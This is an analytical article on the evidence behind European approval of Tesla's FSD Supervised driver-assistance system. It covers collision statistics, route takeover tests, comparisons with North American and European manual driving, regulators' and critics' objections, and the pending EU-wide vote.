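### The European test miles

Tesla has published much of its evidence on an online dashboard of eight studies. The sixth covers driving by the company's own engineering fleet in Europe. In its summary, Tesla reports more than 793,000 miles driven in eight countries, with no major or minor collision due to the system's performance.

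By the zero-failure bound, this record is compatible at 95% confidence with a rate as high as one collision per 265,000 miles. A fleet with one major collision per 660,000 miles, Tesla's estimate for the average American vehicle, would still have about a 30% chance of recording none over the same distance. Using the 993,940 miles that Tesla gives elsewhere in the same study changes little. The bound improves to one collision per 332,000 miles, and the chance falls to 22%.

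Manually driven Teslas in Europe are a more demanding standard than the average American vehicle. The dashboard gives major collision rates by road class for European customers who drive recent Teslas manually. On the test fleet's mix of roads, those drivers would have one major collision per 4 million miles. They would have about a 78% chance of covering the test distance without a major collision, and about a 45% chance of covering it without a minor one. To support a claim that it matches them on major collisions, the fleet would have had to drive about 12 million miles without one.

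Trained test drivers sat behind the wheel throughout. The same study includes 1.95 million miles that Tesla's operators drove manually in Europe to collect training data, also without a collision. The drivers' care could therefore account for the clean record even if the system made mistakes.

RDW compared data from European test cars with data from recent Teslas that lacked the system. Cars without the system would be expected to have only about 0.25 major collisions over 1.8 million km, so the comparison can only have been informative about much more frequent events, such as emergency braking. Tesla reports that automatic emergency braking occurred 77% to 97% less often with the system in Europe than with manual driving. This is a useful sign of smoother driving but only weak evidence about deaths.

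### Six routes, driven 611 times

In another study, test drivers repeatedly drove one difficult route in each of Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. Tesla counted every encounter with a marked feature of the route, such as a roundabout or a crossing, as one test. The car passed if the driver did not have to take over to keep the drive safe or legal. Tesla says that it did not train the network on these routes and that none of the more than 230,000 tests produced a safety-critical event.

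The car passed about 99% of the tests, but each drive contained about 380 of them. Tesla's table lists 2,267 failures, or about one for every 10 km of the roughly 22,900 km driven. There may have been fewer takeovers than failures, since a single mistake at a junction with traffic lights could count as a failure for both features. The car did worst at stop signs and bus lanes, where it failed about 7% of the time.

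The takeover rate is the most direct evidence on the dashboard of how much the system needs its driver. Tesla chose difficult routes, so an ordinary trip should need fewer takeovers. But a car that fails once every 10 km on such streets needs supervision there, and there were no safety-critical events partly because drivers stepped in early enough.

The tests are also far from independent, because the cars repeated the same routes, 184 times in Barcelona. The study is better suited to finding weaknesses in the system than to estimating how often it will crash across Europe.

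### What the North American miles add

The European test fleet lacks the mileage that is available from North America. The dashboard records about 1.9 billion miles driven with the system in North America in 2025, and 382 major collisions over that distance.

European Tesla owners already have far fewer collisions than American ones. When Tesla compared the system's North American record with manual driving in Europe, most of its advantage over manually driven American Teslas disappeared:

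| Road class | Major collisions per million miles, system in North America | Manual Teslas in Europe | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.117 | None (17% fewer to 21% more) |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.252 | 43% fewer (17–61%) |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.454 | 16% fewer (0–28%) |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.619 | 4% fewer (28% fewer to 29% more) |

If the system had the same collision rates in Europe as in North America, it would have about 14% fewer major collisions than manual driving on the mix of roads that European owners drive, with a range of roughly 3% to 24%. If its rates were instead lower in Europe than in North America by as much as human drivers' rates are, it would have about 50% fewer.

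The size of the benefit therefore depends on why European roads are safer. If other drivers there are more careful, the system should benefit too. If Europeans drive more safely because they are used to local trams, narrow streets and priority rules, a system that learned mostly in America may not share that advantage, and might do worse in Europe than in America.

RDW says that the American and European versions of the software differ and are not comparable. An assessor who accepts this can't simply apply the American rate to Europe. Tesla also acknowledges that it did not control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the complexity of the driving within each road class, and that its comparisons are not causal estimates.

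### The first European customers

The Dutch approval allowed Tesla to collect much better evidence. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that customers in five countries drove 102.1 million km with FSD Supervised between 10 April and 24 August 2026, more than 60 times as far as the test fleet.

Teslas using the system had 12 collisions over that distance, while manually driven Teslas had 627 in 1.3 billion km. Tesla describes this as 4.1 times fewer collisions per kilometre. About 64% of the system's kilometres were on highways, compared with 45% of the manual ones. Correcting for this difference reduces the advantage to 3.4-fold, and with only 12 collisions the true figure could be from about 1.9 to 6.5. An earlier count over 65 million km put the uncorrected advantage at 5.2.

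The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to luck. But, as in North America, drivers chose when to use the system and when to take over. Manually driven Teslas had a collision about every 1.3 million miles, much more often than they have major ones, so most of the collisions were probably minor. The distance is also too short to draw conclusions about deaths. Drivers with the German rate of one fatal accident per 210 million km would have about a 61% chance of having none over 102 million km.

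RDW had said in June that nearly 40,000 cars had driven 24 million km in the Netherlands without "relevant incidents", a term it did not define. At the later collision rate, about three collisions would be expected over that distance, and the chance of none would be 6%. Either the fleet was lucky or RDW did not count every collision as relevant.

### Objections from critics

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an independent road safety organisation in Brussels, has led the opposition. Its *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) objected that the system appeared to go beyond even a planned expansion of Regulation 171. An exemption can also become the general rule, because Article 40 starts a discussion about changing the regulation to accommodate the new technology. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) criticised the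 prospect of a closed committee allowing hands-off driving in cities based on one national approval.

In June the council urged ministers to wait for public answers from someone other than Tesla and for meaningful evidence from Dutch roads (ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* (2026)). Waiting would have made the Netherlands the first stage of a European release. But Lithuania and Estonia had already recognised the approval in May, and Denmark and Belgium did so in June, all before any substantial customer record was available.

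Outsiders have had trouble checking the evidence. The Star's *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026), a Reuters report, also describes a Greek regulator who cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic" as showing a very significant drop in accidents. RDW answers that it did not rely on the manufacturer's information alone, but says it cannot always disclose commercially sensitive material. Popa's *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (2026) reports that Tesla asked for its European safety file to stay sealed. The dashboard gives outsiders more information, but it contains Tesla's summaries instead of the underlying records.

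Sleeping drivers matter to the European case because RDW mainly argues that the car keeps its driver attentive. The American films do not refute that argument, because the versions differ, but they are a reason to test driver monitoring separately. A low collision rate among mostly attentive drivers would not show how the car responds to the few who fall asleep.

The objection about speed changed the product most. *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026) reports that in April the Swedish Transport Administration advised rejecting the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. Tesla had examined 708 samples in which the car drove faster than the limit it had detected, and found that the car almost never went faster than the traffic around it. But Tesla selected only samples with another vehicle nearby, so the study doesn't cover speeding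 on an empty road. It also doesn't resolve whether matching the speed of other speeding drivers is acceptable, and more data cannot settle that question.

ETSC argues that authorities should investigate crashes with assisted and automated driving more like aviation accidents, because a software fault in one car is present in every car that runs the same version. RDW's monthly reports may reveal such a fault, but the public would learn about it only if somebody published the findings.

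### The EU-wide vote

The Dutch approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands, though other member states could recognise it for their own territory. RDW explains that the Dutch government has to apply to the European Commission on Tesla's behalf for EU-wide validity, and a committee of member states then votes. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The first five countries to allow the system together had less than 9% of that population.

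Some authorities wanted evidence from their own roads. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, said in June that it was assessing the system's safety particularly in Finnish conditions. France announced in September that it would run its own tests. Both were in effect questioning whether miles driven in other countries are representative of driving in their own.

A vote expected on 6 October did not take place. The Commission's draft agenda for 15 December lists the Dutch request "with possible vote", according to CNA's *EU may vote on authorising Tesla assisted-driving system at Dec 15 meeting*. By early December nearly a dozen countries had approved the system nationally, most of them small.

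After pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla tightened the driver monitoring, renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, and cut the amount by which the car may exceed the posted limit from 50% to 10%. Where the limit is 80 km/h, this lowered the highest speed the system allows from 120 to 88 km/h. These changes address the objections directly, but the system before the committee differs from the one that drove the earlier European miles.

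France said on 4 December that it would vote to authorise Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level, as reported in Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). It asked Tesla to monitor the technology more closely on French roads and to attend quickly to feedback from drivers there. A rejection by the committee would invalidate the national approvals, including the Dutch one. On the same day, Tesla began sending the software to some cars in China.
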